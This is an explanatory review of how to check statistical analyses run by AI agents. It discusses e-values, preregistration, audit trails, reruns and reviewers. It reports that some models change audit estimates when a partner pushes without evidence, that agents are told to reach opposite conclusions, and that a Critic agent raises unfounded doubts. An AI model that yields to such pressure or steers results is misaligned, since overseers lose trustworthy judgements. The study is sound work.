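
Some agents run several tests of one hypothesis and want to add up the evidence, stopping when they have enough. Ordinary p-values are unsuitable for this because each extra check is another opportunity to cross the significance threshold by chance. An alternative is the e-value, a number of zero or more whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and the payout can be $20 or more at most 5% of the time, since otherwise those payouts alone would push the average above $1. In general, rejecting the null when the e-value reaches 1/α gives a false positive rate of at most α.

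Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an agent system called POPPER on this idea. One agent works out something that should be true if the hypothesis is right and designs a test of it, and another agent runs the test and returns a p-value. The software then converts the p-value. The conversion that matches their published example is

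e = 0.5 / √p

The formula 0.5/√p converts a p-value into an e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the e-value averages exactly 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Two such tests give a product of 5 × 5 = 25, which passes the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach that threshold. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which lowers the product.

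In the published example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune signal interleukin-2. The first test gave p = 1.0, so the total was 0.5. The next gave p = 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. A third test failed to produce a p-value, and a fourth, with p = 0.00047, brought the total to about 31. (The formula gives about 61 for the three completed tests, so the software seems to have charged the failed one as another 0.5.)

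Multiplying e-values is valid if each new one has an expected value of at most 1 given everything the earlier tests revealed. E-values from separate groups of patients meet this condition, since *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) states that the product of independent e-values is also an e-value. Repeated ordinary tests on the same patients may not meet it.

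Suppose an agent compares hippocampal volume between patients and controls and gets p = 0.05, an e-value of 2.24. It then tests the left hippocampus, the right hippocampus and the hippocampus as a share of the brain, all in the same people. If the four results are nearly identical, the product of their e-values is about 2.24⁴, or 25. This exceeds the rejection threshold of 20, so the agent rejects the null because of one borderline difference. With ten such near-copies, it would reject whenever the original p-value was below about 0.14. The average of the four e-values is still 2.24, far below the threshold. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) notes that averaging remains valid however the tests depend on each other, though it accumulates evidence much more slowly.

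POPPER tries to meet the condition by letting the agent that designs the tests see only table and column names, their descriptions, and earlier results. The proof also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. That is doubtful for a well-known public imaging cohort, because the model may have read papers about it. A small cohort is a further difficulty, because one test on the 60 heart patients leaves no unused patients for the next.

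Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's error rate on data with shuffled columns. The data came from genetics, economics, sociology and other fields, but not imaging. They set α at 0.1, so the threshold was 10 and the error rate should have been at most 10%. Unless the table says otherwise, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date:

| False positives at a target of 10% | Mixed research questions | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
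|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the check that each test is relevant | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | not reported |

The full system was close to its target and confirmed about 60% of the true hypotheses. The 78% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, shows how much the guarantee depends on the agents. The guarantee assumes valid p-values from relevant tests, which Haiku evidently didn't supply. A better model can fix this problem.

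POPPER controls the error rate for a single hypothesis, not the share of false findings among many, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If it detects 60% of the true hypotheses and wrongly accepts 10% of the false ones, it reports 60 true findings and 90 false ones, so 60% of its findings are wrong. They suggest applying a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the final e-values, but leave testing it to future work.

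### Registering a plan before the analysis

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped analysis plan before running the analysis. It works well when researchers still have to collect the data, because they can't try out the plan first. With a public cohort and an agent that finishes an analysis in minutes, a researcher can try 50 plans in a day and register the one that worked. The time stamp would be genuine and the final run would follow the plan exactly, even though the researcher chose the plan after seeing its result.

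Brain Researcher, the Stanford-led neuroimaging platform, seals each plan with a digital fingerprint, which makes later changes detectable. This doesn't reveal analyses that someone ran elsewhere before sealing the plan. The platform is more useful to a researcher who wants to separate exploratory from confirmatory analyses. Chen and colleagues used it on scans and behavioural data from 138 people in a study of cocaine addiction. The data supported none of the five planned associations, and none of the 70 combinations tested in an exploratory search remained significant after FDR correction. The platform did not classify the search as confirmatory and instead turned it into a plan for a replication.

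Thompson and colleagues suggest that owners of a new dataset publish a description first and release the data only after researchers have had time to register their analysis plans. This restores the protection of preregistration, but only once per dataset.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes that researchers wait for a new model instead of new data. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the final analysis on the first of these to be released. The researcher can't tune a prompt to that model because it doesn't exist when the procedure is registered. In the period studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

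Thomas and colleagues ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers, neither involving scans. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by humans, as human or AI-written. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in 100 food diaries had fewer calories, when the later day did about half the time. They counted a "hack" whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the later day lower in at least 53% of the diaries. In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks found on one model (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diary task. In the part of the study they had preregistered, six of seven hacks failed on the first new model, Grok 4.20.

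The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 diaries, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about three times in ten, and Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would require 59%. Their results table shows that 44 of 184 valid combinations reached 53%. A combination picked at random would therefore fail on the next model about 76% of the time, so the 73% failure rate mostly reflects lucky results not repeating. In the review task, hacks carried over more often than chance would explain.

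The protocol also addresses only the flexibility that arises when the language model itself produces the data, for example by reading radiology reports and deciding whose tumour has grown. In VERITAS, a segmentation network produces the measurements. If the registered plan contains a favourable subgroup or leaves out a covariate that would weaken the result, the next language model to follow it on the same patients should get the same p-value.

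### Held-back patients and second cohorts

New patients provide a test that no amount of earlier analysis can have fitted. They can come from the same cohort, if a data custodian has kept some back, or from a different one:

| | Registering for the next model | Patients held back by a custodian | A second cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses new patients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chance difference between the original groups | Remains | Usually disappears | Usually disappears |
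| Bias from the original scanners | Remains | Usually remains | Disappears unless the second cohort shares it |

If 100 false findings from an overnight search are tested in a new group of patients, only two or three should be significant again in the same direction. Holding back patients for this test leaves a smaller sample for the search. If a custodian holds back half of a study with 64 patients per group, the power to detect d = 0.5 falls from 80% to about 50% in each half, and the chance of finding the effect in both is about 25%.

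Held-back data must be inaccessible to the agent. In a sandbox Sargsyan tested, the held-back files appear not to exist, and the agent's code couldn't read them even when given their exact location. Sargsyan adds that this fails for public data, which a model can get in other ways. ACDC's original split into 100 training and 50 test patients offers no protection now that anyone can analyse all 150.

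Repeated use also weakens this protection. A custodian who checks 20 independent false claims at a threshold of 0.05 has a 64% chance of confirming at least one. But the custodian can count the queries and lower the threshold as they accumulate, which the owner of a downloadable dataset can't do.

A second cohort is the only option in the table that can expose the false 1.2 mL difference between scanners, because another hospital is unlikely to have divided its patients between machines in the same way. It won't help if the error comes from the segmentation network, because a network that misdraws the hippocampus near multiple sclerosis lesions will do so in both cohorts. A failure to replicate is also ambiguous, since the second cohort may be too small, or its patients may be older or less ill.

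### The case for adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that a significant result on one dataset is not verification. They compare data analysis with programming, where an agent can run its code against tests and each failure rules out a wrong version. An agent analyzing data can also try many versions, but without new measurements its attempts mostly add to the number of plausible explanations. Fa and Culjak conclude that results from agents should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

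In one demonstration, two agents running GPT-5.2-Codex analyzed the same NHANES data on vitamin D and depression, with instructions to reach opposite conclusions. One reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 units of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The other reported no association (p = 0.855).

The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. They give the second estimate per single unit. Per 10 units, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. The prompts also strongly influenced the second result, because they told the agent to ignore the survey's sampling design in its main analysis and to adjust for little more than age and sex. The demonstration is therefore better evidence about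 agents that follow instructions to find a particular result than about agents that try to analyze the data honestly.

Fa and Culjak's main argument doesn't depend on this demonstration. They propose that every claim from an agent come with the best attempts to refute it, such as checks for confounding, selection and measurement error. These checks used to take a lot of work, but an agent can now run them with almost none. They regard POPPER as a step in this direction, but point out that in practice it only reanalyses existing data. If nobody recorded which scanner each person was in, an agent could run a thousand checks on the same table without finding the cause of the 1.2 mL difference.

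Requiring an experiment for every claim would be too strict for imaging. A second cohort with reliable masks can show whether patients with a certain tumour type have larger enhancing volumes, because that claim is only about a difference between groups. A claim that changing something, such as a drug dose, would change the scan does need an experiment. When researchers cannot assign the cause to patients, as with an IDH mutation in a tumour, they have to combine evidence from cohorts that have different weaknesses with evidence from laboratory experiments on cells or animals.

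## What the saved record proves and who can check it

Testing a claim in a second cohort can take months, so it makes sense to check the original analysis first. The checker works from the audit trail, meaning the saved plans, masks, code, outputs and logs of a run. A good audit trail lets an outsider see what the agent did without relying on the agent's summary. Someone still has to read the files to judge whether the agent did the right thing.

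### What a VERITAS run leaves behind

Stoffl and colleagues list eleven kinds of saved file. The table groups them and adds the masks, which the list leaves out:

| Saved item | What a checker can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Planning discussion | The reasons the agents gave for the plan | Whether those reasons led to the plan |
| Analysis plan and power calculation | The patients, measurements, test and covariates the agents chose before the test | Whether these choices answer the question |
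| Segmentation request and log | Which patients, structures and moments the network processed | Whether the outlines are right |
| Masks | The volume of each structure and, with the scans, whether the outline fits | Biases too small to see |
| Statistical code | How the script got from masks and records to each result | Whether the method is appropriate |
| Results file | Whether the numbers fit together and match a rerun | Whether the measurements are accurate |
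| Plots | Outliers and impossible values | Errors that shift a whole group |
| Execution logs | Crashes and corrections | Anything that happened in other runs |
| Final discussion and verdict | Whether the verdict follows from the results file | Whether the results file deserves trust |

VERITAS stores the masks in a separate database. Anyone who archives a run needs to include that database, because the statistical script can't run without the masks.

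In the failed IDH runs, the plan and the script both include the adjustment for tumour grade, and the results file contains the coefficient it produced. A glioma expert could find the cause of the wrong verdict by reading the plan, then delete grade from the script and rerun it. A reviewer who didn't know how grade relates to IDH status would see that the three files are consistent and could miss the error.

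Stoffl and colleagues say a single-model baseline with the same wrong answer would leave no such trail. This overstates the difference, because four of their five baselines also write a script where a reader could find the covariates.

They also define six criteria for a sound record: the right type of test, the right patients, correct coding of deaths and censoring, the right variables, complete reporting, and code that matches the plan. The analysis with the IDH error would fail the criterion for variables, since the hypothesis mentions no covariates. But a program can apply that criterion only if someone has listed the variables the hypothesis requires, and such a list exists for the benchmark but not for a new research question. Read literally, the criterion for tests would fail even the ejection-fraction run, because it lists the Mann-Whitney test for group comparisons and the agents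 used a t-test.

### What the 86.6% counts

The VERITAS abstract reports "the highest rate of independently verifiable statistical outputs", at 86.6%. This is the share of runs whose output includes the name of the test, the number of patients in each group, the effect size and the p-value. It does not mean that anyone verified those runs, and a run with invented volumes counts as verifiable if it reports all four items.

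Although 86.6% of the runs reported all four items, only 70.0% of the GPT-5.2 runs on the testable hypotheses led to the correct evidence label. At least about 100 runs must therefore have reported all four items and still ended with the wrong label.

For a simple comparison, the four items are enough for a useful check. In the ejection-fraction run, Cohen's d was −6.15 with 30 patients per group, which gives a t statistic of

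−6.15 × √(30 × 30 / 60) = −23.8

This matches the reported value. For a survival analysis the four items aren't enough, because precision depends on the number of deaths. The MGMT run had a hazard ratio of 0.712 with 273 patients in one group and 105 in the other. With the 217 deaths, a reader can estimate the test statistic as

log(0.712) × √(217 × 0.722 × 0.278) = −2.24

The corresponding p-value is 0.025, close to the reported 0.023. A reader who had only the four items and used all 378 patients instead of the number of deaths would get p = 0.003 and might wrongly suspect an error. The criterion for complete reporting is stricter than the 86.6% measure because it also requires a confidence interval, which would be enough for the check.

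The definition refers to all runs, which would include the 50 on untestable hypotheses. A system should stop on those runs without producing statistics, so a perfect system would score only 92.2%.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| One script for a ready-made table | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| One script that also loads the masks | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| The same, with up to three rounds of revision | 70.5% | 53.6% |
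| The same, following VERITAS's instructions | 68.1% | 57.7% |
| VERITAS | 86.6% | 77.3% |

With the local models, VERITAS performs worse than both single-script baselines. Stoffl and colleagues exclude both from the comparison because, they say, these baselines use ready-made measurements. The first does, but according to their own description, the second loads the masks itself, using the same functions as VERITAS.

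### Linking each number to its code

Most people see only the finished paper, so a separate results file doesn't help them. Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (NEJM AI, 2024) present data-to-paper, a system that turns a dataset into a complete manuscript and can link each number in the text to the code that produced it. It works with tables rather than scans, and the tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date.

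An earlier version of the article, by Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, explains how the links work:

1. A program gives every number in the code's output its own label.
2. The language model writes the results section and must attach the matching label to each number it uses.
3. If the model needs a number that isn't in the output, such as a percentage, it writes a formula and a short explanation, and the program does the arithmetic.
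4. The program sends the text back if a number has no link or the wrong one. If the model marks a value as unknown, the program abandons the run.

A reader can then click from a number in the text to the formula, the table, the output file and the lines of code. These links make it hard for a model to invent or miscopy a result. They would also have helped with the undisclosed rerun in the Moorfields study, because the reported concordance would have linked back to the corrected script instead of the one that crashed.

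Ifargan and colleagues tested the system without human help on five datasets and read every manuscript for errors:

| Task | Manuscripts | With serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey of 253,680 people, question chosen by the system | 5 | 1 |
| Twitter contacts in the US Congress, question chosen by the system | 5 | 1 |
| Coronavirus infections in health workers, question chosen by the system | 4 | 4 |
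| Policy change in newborn intensive care, question supplied | 10 | 1, plus 1 with a lesser error of interpretation |
| Breathing-tube depth in children, many prediction models to compare | 10 | 9 |
| The same task with fewer models, two versions | 10 each | 1 to 2 each |

The team estimates that 80% to 90% of manuscripts for simple tasks have no major errors. This range is uncertain because each set of manuscripts is small. Eight correct manuscripts out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. The test conditions were also favourable because the team had used pilot runs to refine the wording of the questions and data descriptions, and vaguer wording led to more errors.

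Most of these manuscripts had no links, because the team added the feature later. The error rates therefore describe the system without links, and the study didn't measure whether they help reviewers find more errors or find them faster.

Links can't reveal an error in the code they lead to. In the infection dataset, the system merged two files incorrectly or combined time intervals that should have been kept separate, and each wrong number would still have linked to the code that computed it. The program also can't check whether a formula is correct. In the Moorfields study, a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter becomes 1.075⁵, or 1.44, per five letters. A model that wrote 1 + 5 × 0.075 would get 1.375, and the link would pass the check because 0.075 comes from a real result. Words aren't linked, so "shorter survival" could appear next to a correctly linked hazard ratio that means longer survival.

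An imaging version would need a longer chain of links, running from an ejection fraction to the line of code that loads the mask, then to the mask itself, the scan and the version of the segmentation network that produced the mask.

### What outsiders need for a rerun

The requirements depend on how much of the analysis an outsider wants to repeat:

| Needed | Saved script only | Segmentation and script | Agent, from the hypothesis |
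|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saved masks | Yes | No | No |
| Scans and segmentation network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | No | Yes |

The saved script is an ordinary Python program that runs without the language model, so it will still run after the model is withdrawn. It does need the same supporting software. Stoffl and colleagues name the statistical packages, such as SciPy and lifelines, but their paper gives no version numbers. Bootstrapped confidence intervals will also differ slightly between reruns unless the script sets a fixed random seed.

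Access to the data is often harder to arrange. ACDC and UCSF-PDGM are public, but researchers have to apply for cohorts such as UK Biobank and ADNI and accept conditions on their use. A team that has analysed one of these cohorts can publish its code but usually can't share the patient records, so each outside checker needs separate approval. Some agreements may also forbid sending records to an outside company. Checkers then couldn't repeat a run with GPT-5.2, which VERITAS used over the internet, but they could still repeat one with models on the hospital's own computers.

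Repeating the segmentation requires the exact network. The saved segmentation request records that VERITAS used SAT-Nano, a version of SAT. When Stoffl and colleagues switched the local system to SAT-Pro, the share of correct evidence labels fell from 63.4% to 56.6%. The agents also wrote new code for those runs, so the different masks may not explain the whole drop. If a paper named only "SAT", a checker would not know which of the two networks to run, and they produce different masks. Keeping a copy of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, avoids this problem.

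An outsider also needs the language model to run the agent again. Anyone can store a copy of an open-weight model, but a commercial one is available only as long as the company offers it. An app's tools and built-in instructions can also change while the model's name stays the same. The Moorfields researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a Mac app and reported the dates, 27 February to 4 July 2026.

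The data-to-paper software can replay a run from its logs and produce the same manuscript. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers each time, so a replay presumably reuses the recorded answers. A replay shows that the log is complete, but not that a fresh run would reach the same conclusion.

### Runs that nobody saved

A complete record of one run contains no information about the others. When the local version of VERITAS tested the MGMT survival hypothesis 100 times, 26 runs ended in "yes", and a typical run took seven minutes. A user who wanted a "yes" and restarted the system until it gave one would have a 95% chance of getting it within ten runs, or about 70 minutes. The record of the last run would be complete, and its code would give the same result every time, but the record would not show that the user had deleted the earlier runs.

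Researchers can have harmless reasons for restarting a run. Ifargan and colleagues stopped and restarted their fifth run on the health survey three times because the system kept choosing questions too similar to earlier ones. Readers know about these restarts because the article mentions them.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou argue that agents make it easier both to search for a favourable result and to audit that search. Human analysts rarely write down every model they try, but software can automatically log every model an agent tries. In their study, fitting and logging 100 regressions took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. But a log covers only the runs made with the logging software. For the log to be evidence that there were no other runs, a hospital would have to keep the data on its own server, number every run there and prevent users from deleting any.

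### AI reviewers

Reading all these files takes time. Another language model could do some of the reading, but the evidence so far gives little reason to rely on one alone.

Stoffl and colleagues tried the local version of VERITAS without its Critic agent, and with the Critic in every phase instead of only the coding ones:

| Critic | Correct labels | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.2% |
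| Coding phases only | 63.4% | 71.4% |
| Every phase | 53.2% | 66.5% |

The Critic raised unfounded doubts about feasibility and recommended covariate-adjusted tests where a simple comparison would do. Its comments also lengthened the coding agent's input, and the code got worse. The Critic ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model that others have since overtaken, and the test didn't include GPT-5.2. A stronger critic might help.

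In the immigration study and three similar ones, Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents opposing beliefs on questions from political science, health, psychology and biology. The agents reached opposing conclusions, and GPT-5.4 then reviewed their 160 reported analyses for major errors. It passed 137 (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides. Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields each judged the same sample of 40 analyses, and 31 (78%) got a pass from at least two reviewers.

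A high pass rate doesn't mean that the analyses were free of coding errors, because the reviewers saw only a structured summary, about as detailed as a published paper, and not the code or the log. An analysis that dropped 184 patients because of a wrong inequality in its code could have passed. Each reviewer also judged one analysis at a time and couldn't tell that the agent had picked it from 100.

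The AI reviewer and the human experts mostly objected to different analyses. The published agreement figures imply that the AI rejected 11 of the 40 analyses and the human majority rejected nine, but only four of these were the same. They gave the same judgement on 28 analyses, whereas two reviewers rejecting 11 and nine at random would agree on about 25.

An AI reviewer may also change its judgement when someone objects. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested this on nine current models using a financial audit. In one case, a manufacturer had set aside $1.38 million for warranty claims, and the audit team had expected $2.48 million. The company gave two reasons for the gap but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.93 million. After the model made its own estimate, the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague or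 the client's finance chief told it that the figure was too high or too low, without offering new evidence.

The table shows how often the models moved their estimate in the requested direction. It covers only trials in which the first estimate matched the evidence:

| Request | Six GPT-6 and Claude models | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client wants a lower figure | 0% | 0% | 2% |
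| Partner wants a lower figure | 2% | 100% | 90% |
| Client wants a higher figure | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| Partner wants a higher figure | 25% | 100% | 92% |

The client wanted the lower figure because it would make profits look better, but the nine models agreed in only 2 of 371 trials. Adding a hint about a promotion or a job made the models less likely to give way, and most of them reported the hint to a more senior person. The commercial models gave way more often when the partner asked for caution, at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

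Applying this to imaging is an inference. The nearest equivalent of the partner would be a senior researcher who tells an AI reviewer, without giving a reason, that its objection is too strict. The best commercial models would probably maintain their objection. Gemma and Qwen, the two that followed the partner almost every time, are open-weight models that a hospital might choose so that patient data stays on its own computers. The experiment's messages were mild, and real pressure could be stronger and last longer.

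### Human reviewers

Experts also disagree with each other. The three human reviewers in the study by Miao, Pritchard and Zou had an average agreement score of 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One expert's approval is therefore limited evidence that another would approve.

Checking the code takes more skill and time than reading a summary. Wu and colleagues call this extra work a "verification time-tax" and argue that it cancels much of the time an agent saves. They didn't record the hours, so how much time it takes is unknown. In their study, a researcher with six years of experience compared each Moorfields run with the published results, then read the code of the runs that differed. Reviewers of a new study have no published results to show them which scripts need a closer look.

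They recommend checking three things before accepting any output:

- **The model formula.** This is often a single line of code, and all eight completed runs with a supplied plan got it wrong.
- **The cohort rules.** Counting patients after every filter shows where the script drops people.
- **The rows of the analysis table.** The faulty Python run had about 14 rows per eye, compared with six in the reference. Without a reference, a reviewer can follow one patient through the table and check that each new row matches a real change in that patient's record.

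Checks of the summary and its interpretation come after that. For an imaging study, this list also includes the masks. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly benefit experienced analysts, who can audit code quickly, and are risky for beginners, who can't.

Reviewing the work while the agent is still running may take less effort than checking it afterwards. On the breathing-tube task, where nine of ten unsupervised manuscripts failed, Ifargan and colleagues made two or three one-sentence comments per run, mostly on the code, and all three supervised runs succeeded. The run on the infection dataset needed about 15 short comments. But there were only four runs, and the reviewers had built the system and could consult published analyses of the same data.

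### What a paper needs to disclose

Outsiders can plan these checks only if the paper describes how the agent ran. Wu and colleagues report the model version, the dates, the three modes, the number of runs and the prompts. They followed DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision-support systems. Because that guideline was written for tools that advise doctors about patients, it may not cover everything needed to check an agent that carries out a study's statistics.

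The data-to-paper system stamps each manuscript with a notice that AI created it, but readers need more detail to repeat the work. For an imaging study, they need the versions of the language model, the segmentation network and the statistical software, along with the access conditions for the data. The paper should also state which files a person reviewed, since "a human checked the results" could mean anything from reading the abstract to opening every mask. And it should give the number of runs the team started, including abandoned ones, because readers can't work that out from the files of the published run.
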